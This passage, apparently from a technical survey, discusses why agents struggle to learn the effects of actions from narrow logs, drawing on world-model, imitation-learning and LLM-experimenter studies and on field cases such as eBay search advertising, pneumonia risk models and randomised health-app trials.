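One result seems to contradict the claim that an agent cannot identify the effects of its actions from its own narrow behaviour. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), a world model trained on 150 expert trajectories through a maze called Four Rooms predicted the expert's usual move whatever action it was given. After training on 300,000 trajectories from the same source, it responded almost perfectly to the action.

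The proof with the two buildings allows this in two cases. If the expert occasionally makes other moves, a large enough data set contains examples of them. If a step to the left has the same effect in most squares, a model can learn that effect where the expert goes left and apply it elsewhere. A model that ignores its action input after 150 trajectories may therefore just need more data.

Models may also fail to use the variety in their training data. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective so that predictions had to preserve information about the action. With matched training data, this raised a real robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 42 to 71 percent. Better training can therefore fix some models that ignore the action, so a model's failure alone doesn't show that its data lacked overlap.

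### Predicting a model's errors from low coverage

If errors concentrate where data are scarce, the model itself might provide a way to predict them. Hansen and Wang (2026) tested this at a larger scale in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. Their 350-million-parameter model generates video of 200 simulated tasks, and they kept another ten tasks for testing.

A world model trained on narrow behaviour can fail through what has been called action-marginalized hallucination, in which it produces a plausible video that hardly depends on the action. One test for this is to shuffle the recorded actions between examples and measure how much the prediction error grows. If the error grows by less than 10 percent, the model is judged to be ignoring the actions.

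They also propose three warning signals that don't require the true outcome:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again
- how much a prediction still shifts during the last steps of its computation
- how much predictions differ between random seeds.

On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the model's prediction quality was about 0.8 in absolute value, after adjustment for the amount of motion in the scene.

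Those sequences contain actions that somebody took. A model that has settled on the degenerate solution ignores its action input, so it makes the same predictions for an untried action as for the usual one, and all three signals are the same for both. The signals may flag an unfamiliar situation, but they can't flag an untried action in a familiar one.

Hansen and Wang then compared sources of new data by fine-tuning the model with 50 episodes for each of the ten unseen tasks and then using it for planning. Planning scores range from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts at random scores 0.118.

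| New data | Error with shuffled actions, relative to correct ones | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where a warning signal is high | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Adding episodes in which the agent did nothing made the planner perform worse than adding no new data. Random actions weren't much better, although they give perfect overlap in every state they reach. An expert reaches the states that matter for the task, but a random agent rarely does. Human play combined useful states with varied actions and made the model most sensitive to its action input.

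The test set for this sensitivity was half expert episodes and half human play, which favours those two sources. The planning scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for data from real robots.

### Data from earlier and later versions of a policy

*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026), which included a real robot, studied policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. It compared checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved during training. Later checkpoints often succeeded more reliably on average. But when given many attempts from each starting position, they solved fewer of the difficult starts than earlier checkpoints did, because training had narrowed their behaviour.

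Sun and colleagues trained two world models on the same demonstrations of a real-world Push-T task. One model's data also included 200 episodes from an early policy checkpoint, and the other's included 200 from the final checkpoint. They tested both models on 100 episodes from checkpoints in between. The model with early-checkpoint data predicted the next camera images more accurately, with about 22 percent less squared error per pixel (27.9 decibels against 26.8, where higher is better).

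The test covers only actions that the robot took, so it doesn't directly measure predictions for alternatives. Sun and colleagues checked alternatives in simulation, using a learned critic that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. They ran each of eight candidate actions 16 times from the same state to find out which were better. On one task, critics trained on early-checkpoint data picked the better of two actions 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for critics trained on final-checkpoint data. On another task, the figures were 58.9 and 54.7 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so even the better critics had learned little about the alternatives.

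The early and final checkpoints also visit different states, so this study has the same ambiguity as the branches in Push-T. Resolving it on hardware would require returning the robot and block to exactly the same position before each alternative action.

Wu and colleagues tested how exact such a reset must be by adding errors to the restored states in their simulator. Planning success stayed within 7 percent of its level with exact resets, even with errors up to 8.7 times the size of a typical action effect. But the error in the predicted action effects, measured in the worst zone, rose from 0.22 to 6.66. The standard model, with no paired trials, had an error of 0.74. The estimated effects were therefore useless for anything that depends on their size, such as a side-effect score.

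## Experiments on agents that learn from others' records

Many modern agents start from a language model trained on text about the actions of millions of people. Such an agent may never have shut a vent in a stuffy room, but its training text probably includes reports by engineers who did. Its data therefore cover much more than its own log, so the gaps in that log might not matter.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a good case that experimental results are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. Text on the internet describes many experiments and debugging sessions, including what people tried, what happened and often why.

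Suppose engineers have shut the vent at high carbon dioxide in 100 similar buildings, and found that 90 were draughty and 10 were warm-air buildings. An agent that knows these reports would expect opening the vent in a new building to add 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 percentage points of cold hours. That is much better than no estimate, but opening the vent prevents cold hours in one building out of ten, and the agent still can't tell from its own log whether it is in one of those. To find out, it needs either a report that links the building's type to something it can see, such as the vent's position, or to shut the vent and observe the result. It might also learn how to run that trial from the engineers' reports.

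### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to experiment without acting during training. In their main task, five variables, A to E, influence one another through a causal network that changes every episode. The agent first gets five steps to explore, and in each step it can push one variable up or down and see how the others change. It then has to make a named variable as large as possible.

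During training, the agent only imitated an expert, which intervened on each variable in turn and then took the best action. The variable D never influenced the variable E in the training networks, even indirectly, but in the test networks it was either the best variable for raising E or a link in the chain leading to E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward in the test networks. Its choices matched the best action more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

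The researchers then trained and tested agents without interventions. Some agents skipped the exploration phase, and others watched the network run undisturbed. Those that watched did better than those that skipped exploration, but both groups did much worse than agents that could intervene. The successful agents had learned a method from the expert, but they still needed to intervene themselves to find out how each new network worked.

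The method also depended on varied training examples. The original data included 1,277 different network structures. With only 428, the agent still coped with some new structures, but less well. With 195, it did poorly and overfitted to the structures it had seen. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in earlier imitation agents, which learned the causal structures in their training data but failed on new configurations.

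Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a word game, it had to change objects and choose among them to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could identify the third by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

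These records were unusually helpful because the expert tested every relevant variable and the learner saw everything the expert used. Most records of behaviour come from people or machines trying to complete a task rather than test variables.

### Watching another agent play

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, an active agent played and learned from the results, while a passive agent learned from the same data in the same order. The two had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights.

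The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well from the same data that had been enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair disagreed about the best action in more than 75 percent of states on average. They tended to agree on the value of actions that the active agent usually took, but agreed much less on the value of other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew with training.

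An active agent that overrates an action soon tries it and corrects the mistake, but a passive agent has to wait for its partner to try the action, which may rarely happen. The partner sometimes acted at random, so the data had some overlap. When Ostrovski and colleagues increased this randomness, the passive agents came closer to their partners' scores. Adding randomness to the game itself made no substantial difference.

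Another version of the experiment comes close to an agent that learns only from its own narrow behaviour. A competent agent stopped training but kept playing, and a copy of it trained on the resulting data. The copy began with exactly the same weights, so the data came from its own original policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

When 10 to 20 percent of a passive agent's training data came from its own play, the performance gap between the agent and its partner shrank substantially. The gap disappeared when that share reached half.

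The failures came from neural networks that generalised wrongly to actions with little data, so these results don't show that the missing values were unidentifiable. With enough data, an agent that stored a separate value for every state and action could learn the value of any action in the log, however rare. Lampinen's agents avoided the generalisation problem because they copied the expert's actions and didn't have to estimate the value of the alternatives.

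### Do language-model agents run the right experiments?

More recent studies have used language models as the experimenters. These studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may score higher.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o to work out the hidden rules behind short programs, artificial languages and equations. Given random examples, it stopped improving after about 10, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. When it only read the queries and answers from such a session, it did worse than in the session itself. But that record left out the analysis GPT-4o had written between queries, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing them.

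An agent can also do better with another agent's records than with its own. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models investigated simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits. On 43 of the organisms, they found the correct fault in 9 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the model, when they used their own investigations. When all seven read the same records instead, they found it in 37 to 77 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 42 of the 43 records, and it tested every gene in every session. Some of the other models tested only about a quarter of the genes, so the shared records gave them much better coverage.

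The agents were better at repairing organisms than at identifying their faults. Opus 4.6 was tested on 20 organisms of medium difficulty and restored healthy traits in all of them, but it identified the fault in only 11. Changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without revealing it.

Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would distinguish the true fault from the alternatives. The agents chose such an experiment 24.1 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for random choice. They ran at least one in 91 percent of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions, so an agent can have the data it needs and still not learn the effect. When models were given a full record, the two competing faults and the predicted results under each, they picked the right fault 88 to 100 percent of the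 time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they did so 51 to 74 percent of the time.

Missing data still limited the agents. The agent never found the fault in the 108 sessions where it did not alter the faulty gene. Agents that altered the gene in only one direction succeeded 4 percent of the time, while those that altered it in both directions succeeded 71 percent of the time. Some of this difference may arise because agents that already suspect the right gene test it more thoroughly.

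*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler puzzle. Two of four objects can switch on a machine. Under one rule either one is enough, and under the other both must be on the machine together. The player tests any combinations and then names the two objects and the rule.

| Player | Solved, either object enough | Solved, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
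| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

If the machine needs both objects to switch on, testing them one at a time never works, so a player has to try combinations. Several models that did well under the easier rule did badly under this one. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues stress that it fell short of the top human players, but they had selected those players for their perfect scores.

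Another group of adults watched the active players' tests. When both objects were needed, 45 percent of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of the active players. Both groups had the same evidence, so missing data doesn't explain the difference. The models took part only as active players, so the study can't show whether models would also do worse as watchers.

### Good predictions without knowledge of causes

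Passive records can improve an agent's predictions while worsening its knowledge of causes. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents studied imaginary crystals whose properties influence one another. They had to predict a new crystal's resonance frequency from its other properties and report which properties influence which. *CausaLab* scores the report from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent found every causal link and added no false ones.

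With six variables and only passive records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 percent of the time but scored 0.47 on the causal links. With a mixture of records and its own interventions, it predicted the frequency correctly 80 percent of the time and scored 0.80 on the causal links. The agent can predict the frequency just by knowing how it varies with the properties it can see, but to know what heating the crystal would do, it also needs to know which other properties the heat would change. An agent judged by its forecasts would therefore look better with the passive records, even though it learned less about side effects from them.

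Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On systems with four variables, its correct predictions rose from 48 to 90 percent, but it recovered the causal links less well. The agents also often stopped too early, leaving about half of their permitted interventions unused. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its correct predictions from 48 to 60 percent.

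### What other people knew and what they left out

Other people's records contain more kinds of action than an agent's own log, but people often act on information that they don't record. Gasse and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers brake when they see somebody waiting to cross, but the car's camera shows the person only once they step in front of the car. In the data, braking comes first and a person appears afterwards. A naive learner could conclude that braking makes people appear, and that it can avoid hitting anyone by never braking. The agent's own log would not have this confounding.

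Records may also omit failures. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 30 language models historical data on drones that had returned from missions. In some scenarios, a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, so most survivors have damaged antennas. A designer who sees only the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones less likely to survive. The models could test designs on 200 drones before choosing a final one. The best model's drones survived 68 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 85 percent for the best possible designs. The models explored too few designs and sometimes abandoned good ones they had already found. Only 5 to 7 percent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the final report.

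An agent can still use confounded records if it treats them as limits on what is possible. Gasse and colleagues return to the door with two buttons, where A works when the light is red and B works when it is green. The light is red 60 percent of the time. A colour-blind agent watches somebody who can see the light. This person presses A 90 percent of the time when the light is red and 40 percent of the time when it is green, and otherwise presses B.

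The person presses A 70 percent of the time, and the door opens after A in 54 percent of all cases, so the success rate of A is 54/70, or 77 percent. For B it is 24/30, or 80 percent. B therefore has the higher success rate in the record, although A is the better choice for a colour-blind agent.

The limits come from the cases in which the person pressed the other button. Pressing A might have opened the door in none of those cases or in all of them, so

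$$
P(\text{A, open})\;\le\;P(\text{open}\mid do(\text{A}))\;\le\;P(\text{A, open})+P(\text{not A})
$$

This gives a range of 54 to 84 percent for A and 24 to 94 percent for B. The agent tries each button 10 times and, by bad luck, each works 5 times. From these trials alone, it would estimate 50 percent for both, but the record rules out anything below 54 percent for A. It therefore raises its estimate for A to 54 percent and correctly prefers A.

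The width of each range is the share of cases in which the person took a different action. If nobody ever takes an action, its range is 0 to 100 percent. Records from ten thousand buildings that all open the vent when carbon dioxide is high would therefore be no more informative about the effect of keeping it shut than the record from one building.

Gasse and colleagues train one model with a hidden variable to explain both the observed records and the agent's own trials, instead of calculating these limits separately. The hidden variable can influence the other person's actions but not the agent's. They tested this on the door and on a longer puzzle about finding a hidden tiger, with 512 observed samples and varying numbers of the agent's own trials. The combined model learned faster than both a model that ignored the observed records and one that treated them as the agent's own. These are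 toy problems. The method also requires the agent to know which data came from its own trials, and it assumes that both sets of data come from the same environment.

### Imitating actions or comparing them

Even a record with good coverage and no confounding helps only if the agent uses it to compare actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* examines robots that first predict a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then infer which action goes with it. This looks like planning, but *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that, with perfect training on demonstrations, the robot simply reproduces the demonstrator's choices. With h for the history so far, a for the action and y for the future,

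$$
\sum_y P(y\mid h)\,P(a\mid h,y)=P(a\mid h)
$$

Suppose a demonstrator opens the vent in 90 percent of the hours with a certain history. The model picks a likely future and then an action that fits it. Across the futures it might pick, the model also opens the vent in 90 percent of those hours, whether or not that is a good idea. Predicting futures may make training more efficient, but it doesn't change what the model learns to do.

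A policy learned in a world model works differently, because it predicts the outcome of each possible action and chooses the best. The imitating robot's two predictions contain some of the necessary information:

$$
P(y\mid h,a)=\frac{P(y\mid h)\,P(a\mid h,y)}{P(a\mid h)}
$$

If there is no confounding, this is the distribution of outcomes when somebody imposes action a, so a planner could use the same trained network to improve on the demonstrator. But the formula again gives 0 divided by 0 for an action that the demonstrator never takes.

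An example in the same paper quantifies this gap. The demonstrator always takes an action worth 0.5. An alternative is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the demonstrations are identical in both. An imitator never tries the alternative, so it loses 0.5 in the world where the alternative is better. An agent that chooses between the two actions by a fair coin toss loses 0.25 on average in either world, and no rule based only on the demonstrations can guarantee a smaller loss. An agent that tries the alternative once learns which world it is in and can choose the better action from then on. If the outcomes were noisy, it would need more trials.

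## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies and hospitals often follow the same policy for years and draw conclusions from the records it produces. Sometimes they later change the policy or test it against an alternative, which shows how accurate those conclusions were.

### eBay switches off its search advertising

eBay used to pay search engines for every click on its advertisements, which appeared above the ordinary results. People who clicked often bought something, and eBay sold more in the regions and weeks in which it spent more on advertising. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested whether the advertising caused these sales by switching it off.

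In a first test in March 2012, eBay stopped buying advertisements on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that contained the word "eBay", but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from Yahoo and Microsoft fell by 5.6 percent, but clicks from Google also fell, and after allowing for this the loss was only about 0.5 percent. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the advertisement clicked on the free link below it instead.

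For other searches, such as "used guitar", eBay switched off its Google advertisements in about 30 percent of American metropolitan areas and left them on elsewhere. Standard estimates from eBay's spending and sales figures implied a return of more than 4,100 percent, or more than 1,600 percent when adjusted for region and date. The return estimated from the experiment was −63 percent (95 percent confidence interval −124 to −3 percent), which means eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar it spent on advertising.

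The estimates were confounded by people's intention to buy, which the log did not record. eBay paid per click, so people who had already decided to shop there raised both its spending and its sales when they clicked an advertisement and bought something. Customers therefore partly determined how much eBay spent. More years of data on the same spending would have repeated the error. There was also little overlap for searches that included eBay's name, because the company had few records of such searches without an advertisement.

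The advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. These results are for short-term sales by a very well-known company and might be quite different for a little-known one.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

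Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data. The clinical explanation is that hospitals usually admitted them directly to intensive care, and this treatment was effective enough to lower their death rate. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that recommended home treatment for these patients because of their low risk would have taken away the intensive care that was protecting them.

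Here the hospitals' policy is to treat asthmatic patients intensively, so the data include few if any outcomes for similar patients sent home. Any who did go home were probably less ill, and their survival would be a poor guide to what would happen if the rest were sent home too.

Testing the model on new patients would not have revealed the problem. One data set from the project has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent died. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The newer model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, and it also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the rule helped predict their deaths too.

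The original researchers decided against using neural networks, their most accurate models, on patients. If the networks had learned the asthma rule, they might also have learned other dangerous rules that nobody could see. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86 percent of the time on one data set, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. In logistic regression, a researcher could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive, but would have to use medical knowledge to set its size because the records don't show how large it should be.

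This case rests on a clinical explanation, not an experiment. Nobody sent asthmatic patients home at random, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. The explanation is very plausible, but we don't know from it how much of the lower death rate came from intensive care and how much from arriving early. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also seemed to lower the risk. They would investigate these further before changing the model.

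### Accidental variation in logs

A company that has never run an experiment may still have changed its software many times. Each version might be deterministic, but if two versions act differently in the same situation, their combined log contains both actions. Strehl, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, show how to use this accidental exploration. They treat the sequence of versions as if it were a single random policy:

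$$
\bar\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a\mid x)
$$

Here π_t is the version running in round t, and the average is the share of rounds in which the version running at the time would choose action a in situation x. An analyst can estimate this share from the log and use it as the propensity in inverse propensity weighting. When the estimated share falls below a fixed minimum, Strehl and colleagues use the minimum instead, which caps the weights.

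Suppose a building alternates daily between two versions of the vent controller, one that opens the vent above 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide and one that opens it above 1,400. Between 1,000 and 1,400 ppm, the vent is open about half the time. If the neighbouring room is cold in 150 of 500 such hours with the vent open and in 50 of 500 with it shut, opening the vent raises the share of cold hours by 20 percentage points. Above 1,400 ppm, both versions always open the vent, so the log still contains no information about what would happen there if the vent were shut.

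Suppose the building uses the first version all winter and the second all spring. The counts could be the same, but the weather might account for all 20 points. The method of Strehl and colleagues assumes that situations and potential outcomes follow the same distribution throughout the log. When the version changes only once, the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the version.

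The reason for a change matters as much as its timing. If an engineer installs a new version on a date set months earlier, the change is unlikely to be related to that week's cold hours. If the engineer installs it because the neighbours complained, the change probably follows an unusually cold week. The next week would tend to be milder under either version, so the new version would seem to have reduced the cold hours. eBay's spending also varied a great deal between regions and weeks, but this variation was misleading because customer demand helped to cause it.

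Accidental variation is therefore most trustworthy when versions alternate many times, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, while other conditions stay much the same. An analyst needs a record of when each version ran and why someone changed it, which a log of only situations, actions and outcomes doesn't provide.

### A shop that recommended clothes at random

It is safer to introduce the variation on purpose. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) published records from ZOZO, Japan's largest online fashion retailer. Each time the site recommended items to a user, it randomly chose one of two policies. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, a learning algorithm that picks each item with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

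In the largest campaign, which had 80 items, users clicked on about 0.35 percent of the random recommendations and 0.50 percent of those from Thompson sampling. The shop lost clicks by recommending items at random, but every item had the same chance of being shown. With about 1.37 million random recommendations, each item appeared roughly 17,000 times, which is enough to estimate a click rate of 0.35 percent to within about 0.09 percentage points.

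The data can also be used to test methods that learn from logs. An analyst can predict one policy's click rate using only the other policy's records, then compare the prediction with the click rate observed when the shop ran the first policy. According to *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, this was the first public data set to include several policies from real use along with their exact programs.

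Such a check tests the method only on policies the shop ran. It also covers only clicks on these items, so it can't show what would have happened if the site had recommended nothing.

### Health apps that never become certain

Researchers have built several health apps in which an algorithm learns when a message helps but always keeps some randomness in its choices. HeartSteps suggests short walks, Oralytics reminds people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, and MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use.

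| Trial | Decisions | Probability of sending a message | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, first version | 5 a day for 42 days | Always 0.3 | 3.3 |
| HeartSteps, second version | 5 a day for 90 days | 0.1 to 0.8 | 10 |
| Oralytics | 2 a day for 70 days | 0.2 to 0.8 | 5 |
| MiWaves | 2 a day | 0.2 to 0.8 | 5 |

The last column is one divided by the smallest probability of either sending or not sending a message. This is the largest weight a single decision can receive in inverse propensity weighting.

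Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe how the limits work in the second version. Every night, the algorithm updates its beliefs about the effect of a suggestion in different circumstances. At each decision it calculates the probability p that sending one is worthwhile, allowing for the annoyance that too many suggestions may cause later. It then sends a suggestion with probability

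$$
\min(0.8,\ \max(0.1,\ p))
$$

Even when the algorithm is 99 percent sure that a suggestion would help, it withholds it 20 percent of the time. Liao and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, it lets other scientists analyse the data after the trial, which is difficult when the probability of sending a suggestion is close to 0 or 1. Second, the algorithm keeps exploring, so it can still detect changes in how people respond, which a greedy learner might never do.

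*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) says Oralytics limits its action probabilities so that the study has enough statistical power to answer scientific questions. *reBandit* (2024) says the limits in MiWaves make it easier to analyse the study afterwards and to evaluate other policies from its data.

Because of these limits, a participant in Oralytics whom prompts never help still gets at least 28 of them on average over 140 decisions, and one whom they always help misses at least 28 on average. Researchers can accept this because an unnecessary reminder to brush one's teeth does little harm. But HeartSteps never sends a suggestion when its sensors detect that someone may be driving, so there is no overlap in those situations and the trial can't measure how a suggestion would affect a driver.

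Long runs of prompts can also be rare despite the limits. When the probability of sending a prompt is at its minimum of 0.2, a participant gets ten prompts in a row in about one in 10 million sequences of ten decisions. The trials therefore provide good data on the effect of one message, but much less on what months of constant messages would do.

### What the trials found

The first version of HeartSteps, with 37 participants, illustrates the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing an effect. A person's step count over the previous half hour strongly predicted their count over the next half hour, but it did not significantly predict how much a suggestion would change that later count. Liao and colleagues therefore used the earlier count to predict steps but left it out of their model of the suggestions' effect.

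The study also found strong evidence that suggestions became less effective the longer a person had been taking part. If the app had sent suggestions at every opportunity for three weeks and none for the next three, this decline would have been mixed up with everything else that changed over the six weeks. Because the app chose at random whether to send one, five times a day, the researchers could estimate the effect separately at each stage.

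In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the algorithm in the first Oralytics trial had learned when prompts help or had only seemed to. They analysed data from 72 of the 79 people in the trial, because an engineering problem had spoiled the data of the other seven.

To find out, they built a simulator from the trial data and changed it so that prompts had no effect in one chosen situation. They then reran the whole trial 500 times. If the algorithm often seemed just as confident in these simulated trials as in the real one, its confidence could be due to chance. They repeated this for 16 situations and highlighted three:

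| Time | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | About 28 seconds | 20% of the time | No | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning | About 100 seconds | 45% of the time | Yes | A prompt doesn't help | Probably real |
| Morning | About 28 seconds | 45% of the time | No | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

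In the last of these situations, the algorithm's estimates became steadily more favourable to prompts during the trial, and anyone following them would have thought it was discovering a real effect. So even when overlap makes an effect identifiable, a learner's estimate of it can be wrong if there is little data.

Other researchers have since used the Oralytics data to study new questions. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) required data on when people brush without a recent reminder. It used only occasions without a prompt, which still left an average of 53 brushing times for each of 68 participants. If the app had always sent a prompt, there would have been no such data.

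*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) explains that the app randomised only whether to send a prompt. It sent prompts at fixed times throughout the trial, based on when participants had said they usually brushed. People didn't always brush on schedule, so the gap between prompt and brushing varied anyway. But somebody who brushes late may be tired or out for the evening, which could also affect how well they brush. The trial therefore supports conclusions about sending a prompt at the planned time much better than conclusions about sending it earlier or later.

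### Keeping the record accurate

Known propensities are useful only if the software does what the log records. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports how this worked in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials. Checks never found a probability outside its limits in either trial, but other problems occurred.

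Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent out schedules before receiving all of them from the algorithm, so some people got blank ones. An analyst who didn't know this might have counted prompts that never reached a phone. In MiWaves, the list of participants became misaligned after staff removed some fraudulent participants, and one person received the option that the algorithm had chosen for somebody else. The teams fixed these faults and recorded which decisions they had affected.

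The designers also prepared for crashes. If Oralytics couldn't construct a new schedule from its learned policy, it chose each action with probability 0.5, and MiWaves did the same if its policy failed to assign an action. A failure of the learning algorithm therefore didn't remove the overlap. Sending nothing by default would have been simpler, but each crash would then have produced a stretch of data with only one action.

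### Comparing a learning system with no system at all

Randomizing messages within an app measures the effect of one message compared with no message at that moment, but not the effect of the whole app compared with never having it. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a trial that tested this with 7,711 people. One group received exercise messages chosen by a learning algorithm. The other groups received random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule, or no messages.

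| Group | Daily steps before the trial | Change in month 1 | Change in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | +390 | +289 |
| Random messages | 5,594 | +467 | +353 |
| Fixed rule | 5,615 | +440 | +354 |
| Learning algorithm | 5,606 | +676 | +490 |

In the first month, people with the learning algorithm walked 676 more steps a day than before. People without messages also walked 390 more, perhaps because of the season or because they knew they were in a study. The algorithm's benefit was therefore about 286 steps a day, less than half of the increase the researchers would have seen if they had followed only people with the algorithm. In the second month, the benefit was about 201 steps a day.

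The comparison with random messages shows that the choice of message mattered. In the first month, the algorithm's messages added about 209 more steps a day than random messages did. Random messages added only 77 more than no messages, a difference that may be due to chance. The algorithm had found something useful, but its own record of rising step counts would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

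### Field trials and simulators

A field trial measures average effects. It can't replay the same moment with a different action, as a simulator can, so even perfect randomisation wouldn't show whether a particular prompt made a particular person brush their teeth.

A field trial can reveal effects its designers didn't expect. The Oralytics simulator can't reveal that prompts do harm, because Trella and colleagues considered such an effect nonsensical and built in the assumption that a prompt never makes brushing worse. If prompts do annoy some people into brushing less, simulated trials will never show it, but a real trial with prompts sent at random could.

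Simulated results can also look more certain than they are. Trella and colleagues used the simulator to compare a single policy learned from all participants with a separate policy for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate ones. The standard error of each figure was only 0.05 seconds, because they ran 500 simulated trials. But every trial used models of the same 72 people. More trials would shrink the standard error further without correcting any mistake in those models.

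Brushing quality was zero at 47.7 percent of decision times in the real trial and at 47.3 percent in the simulated trials. This close match suggests that the simulation reflects how people behaved under the policy that produced the data. A different policy may lead to situations that rarely occurred in the trial, such as someone receiving every possible prompt for weeks, and the match is little evidence that the simulation is accurate in those situations.

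Data from one deployed system can also be hard to apply to the next. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how data from the first HeartSteps trial helped to design the second. The second trial moved from Michigan to Seattle and from healthy adults to people with high blood pressure, and the original activity tracker was no longer available. The new algorithm was also meant to use a measure of app use that the first trial hadn't recorded, so its designers had to start from an assumption about that measure and let the new trial's data correct it.

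The cases in this section show that errors in conclusions from logs can be large enough to reverse a decision, even for an organisation with plenty of data and a strong financial interest in the right answer. They don't show how often such conclusions are wrong. eBay's experiment became famous partly because the difference was so large, and a company whose test confirms its estimates has less reason to publish.

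Field trials can also reveal effects only on the outcomes that somebody records. HeartSteps counts steps after each suggestion but does not directly measure how burdensome the suggestions are. Its algorithm estimates that burden from how many it has recently sent. Randomisation would let researchers identify a suggestion's effect on a person's mood or on the meeting it interrupted, but only if they also measured those outcomes.

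## What side-effect penalties need to know

An agent rewarded only for clean air has no incentive to keep the room next door warm. Its designers could subtract reward for every cold hour, but to cover every side effect this way, they would have to think of each one in advance. Several researchers have instead proposed a general penalty, which lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how much its action changes the world compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. Calculating this penalty requires knowing what would have happened under the baseline, and a narrow log may not contain that information.

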